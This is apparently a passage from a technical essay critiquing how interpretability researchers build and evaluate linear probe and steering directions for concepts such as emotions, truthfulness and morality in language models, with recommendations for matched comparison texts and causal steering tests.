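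Mueller and colleagues tested two other explanations for the side effects. When they steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so the side effects don't come from interactions between features. The features that detect a concept might also differ from those that control it, so the team also chose features by their estimated influence on the final-layer probes. This made the effects larger but slightly less selective. However, setting a feature to five times its normal maximum is a strong intervention. Steering random features equally hard would show how much of the change is general disruption.

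Sadeghi and Becker found that even within a single concept, the direction that detects the concept best is not always the best for steering. Across truthfulness and sentiment in three models, their best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But steering with the best truthfulness probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. Sadeghi and Becker did not measure which other concepts changed.

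Some of the gap may come from directions that help a probe but have little influence on the model. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), researchers restricted probes for 50 concepts to directions that strongly affect later processing. Steering improved substantially, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Steering can also fail at a layer where the concept is present. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B contained information about five families of factual concepts, but that information did not line up with the directions the model uses to choose its next word, and steering there had no effect.

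### Twenty concepts and an average of 0.83

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, by Radwan, Liu and colleagues, includes a table of 20 concepts, such as fear, shame, sarcasm, urgency and complexity. The average AUROC is 0.97 on the diagonal and 0.83 off it. The researchers take this gap as evidence that their method finds "concept-specific" directions rather than one general emotional axis.

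The gap between the two averages shows that the 20 directions differ. If they were identical, every probe would get the same score on a given concept, and the averages would be equal. But the probes still respond to each other's concepts. The average transfer score of 0.83 is far above the roughly 0.5 expected from concept-specific probes. On urgency, the directions for the other 19 concepts averaged 0.97, as high as the average for probes on their own concepts. The lowest average for the other 19 directions was 0.65, on how specific or vague a text is.

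The 0.83 is harder to interpret because the researchers kept, in each cell, whichever orientation of the direction gave the higher AUROC, so a score of 0.17 would appear as 0.83. We can't tell whether fear's direction gives urgent stories high scores or low ones. Choosing the higher score also raises the score expected by chance. With ten test stories at each end of a concept, an unrelated direction would average about 0.61. The paper reports that random directions score about 0.51 on film reviews, but gives no such baseline for this table.

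The texts are a bigger concern. For each concept, the researchers wrote nine short stories and had a Qwen model paraphrase each one 50 times. They averaged the activations for each story at the next-to-last layer of Qwen3 4B and took the axis along which the nine averages varied most. They then tested this axis on new stories about each concept.

The nine stories for the paper's pleasantness axis differ in more than pleasantness. In the fear story, someone walking home at night hears footsteps quicken behind them. In the neutral one, someone waits in line at a post office. The two differ in urgency, danger and pace as well as fear. If the stories about urgency differ in similar ways, a fear direction will rank them well even in a model that represents fear and urgency separately. The method also finds the largest difference among the nine stories without using labels, so that difference may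 not be the intended concept.

One experiment in the paper suggests that at least some of the overlap is avoidable. Radwan and colleagues subtracted the politeness direction from the happiness direction. This lowered the happiness direction's AUROC for politeness from 0.793 to 0.560 and raised its AUROC for happiness from 0.912 to 0.988, so the original direction had included a good deal of politeness that didn't help it detect happiness. Together, the two directions sorted generated texts into the four combinations of happiness and politeness with 79% accuracy. On three collections of natural text, accuracy was only 42% to 47%, where guessing would get 25%. The transfer scores also come from texts written for the purpose, so they may not carry over to natural text either.

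Using other directions for the same concepts could also produce a quite different table. After the researchers removed the pleasantness axis from the activations, a new sentiment probe trained on film reviews still reached an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.909 before the removal.

### How a shared comparison set creates overlap

The text that a probe learns to reject can matter as much as the text it learns to detect. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, published in August 2026, Reblitz-Richardson measured this effect with probes on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The results are average cosines between the probes' directions, not transfer scores:

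| Concepts | Comparison text | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts | One set of 40 neutral statements, shared by all six | 0.53 |
| Six moral concepts, such as care, fairness and loyalty | A matched neutral twin for each sentence | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral concepts, such as sentiment, tense and topic | A matched twin for each sentence | 0.013 |

A matched twin resembles the original sentence in length, structure and topic but lacks the concept. The probes for the non-moral concepts were perfectly accurate with either kind of comparison text, so the difference would not have shown up in their accuracy.

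When probes share one set of neutral statements, each probe learns partly to recognise those statements. Suppose that informal texts have an average activation of (1, 0, 0), past-tense texts (0, 1, 0) and the neutral statements (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the neutral average gives an informality direction of (1, 0, −1) and a past-tense direction of (0, 1, −1). Their cosine is 0.5, although the informal and past-tense averages have no component in common. If each concept had its own neutral texts, with averages on different components, the cosine would be 0. The measured values of 0.53 and 0.013 are close to these, even though Reblitz-Richardson used trained probe weights instead of differences of means.

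The effect on a transfer table could be large. If the noise is equal in every direction and the test texts use the same neutral set, a cosine of 0.5 halves the separation, so probes that score 0.97 on their own concepts would score 0.83 on unrelated ones. Radwan and colleagues' table has the same two averages. The match is a coincidence, since nothing in their method suggests that the 20 concepts shared a neutral set. But the calculation shows that these averages can arise even when a model represents every concept separately.

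The moral concepts fall between the two extremes. Their average cosine is well above that of the matched non-moral concepts, so the moral probes seem to share something. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because care, fairness and loyalty are more closely related to each other than sentiment, tense and topic are. Six related emotions, each with matched twins, would make a better reference and would help show whether the shared part is moral or just emotional.

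The measured overlap also depends on the type of probe. At the first layer, the moral directions had an average cosine of 0.22 when they came from trained probe weights and 0.41 when they came from differences of means. Each trained probe had 2,048 weights but only 64 training sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the sentences and retrained the probes, the new directions typically had cosines of 0.74 to 0.85 with the originals. This instability probably lowers the cosines between concepts.

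Reblitz-Richardson repeated the measurement in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 30 short moral scenarios that other researchers had written and validated. The average cosine at one layer was 0.62, and the paper counts this positive overlap as a successful replication. But the test compared all six moral concepts with a shared neutral baseline. A shared baseline gave an average cosine of 0.53 even for non-moral concepts, so a positive cosine here is weak evidence that the moral concepts have anything in common.

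### Making a table more informative

The most important improvement is to use matched comparison text in both the training and the test sets. For the truth and sentiment sentences proposed earlier, this means comparing each pleasant sentence with an unpleasant one about the same subject, rather than with a general collection of neutral facts. Covering every combination of labels soon becomes impractical as concepts are added, since 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. Choosing each label at random, as Mueller and colleagues did, is much easier. With 1,000 texts, the correlation between any two labels would usually be within about 0.06 of zero.

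Some pairs of concepts can't appear in every combination. For instance, it would be hard to write a story that is both calm and urgent. For such pairs, it is better to report that the data can't separate the two concepts than to include a transfer score that appears to separate them.

The table should also include a few concepts that have no obvious connection to the others, such as tense or whether the subject is singular or plural. Their probes need the same number of examples, kind of comparison text and training method as the other probes. Researchers should report AUROCs without flipping them, because scores of 0.3 and 0.7 have different implications for a monitor.

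The table should be accompanied by a causal test. Researchers could steer the model along each concept's difference of means and record the change in every other concept, ideally in the text the model writes as well as in the outputs of other probes. They should set the steering strength so that every direction disturbs neutral text equally, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, and should include random directions at strengths set the same way. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing a moral concept's direction affected text about that concept more than text about the others, but describes the result as preliminary because the experiment had no random direction for comparison. When Cho and colleagues ablated the moral direction, they also checked ratings of animal sizes, which is another useful safeguard.

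The relative importance of these results depends on the use. A monitor only reads activations, so its developer mainly needs to know that its score doesn't change with other concepts. Someone who wants to make a model more truthful without making its output more negative needs steering results, because even a perfect transfer table can't rule out that side effect.
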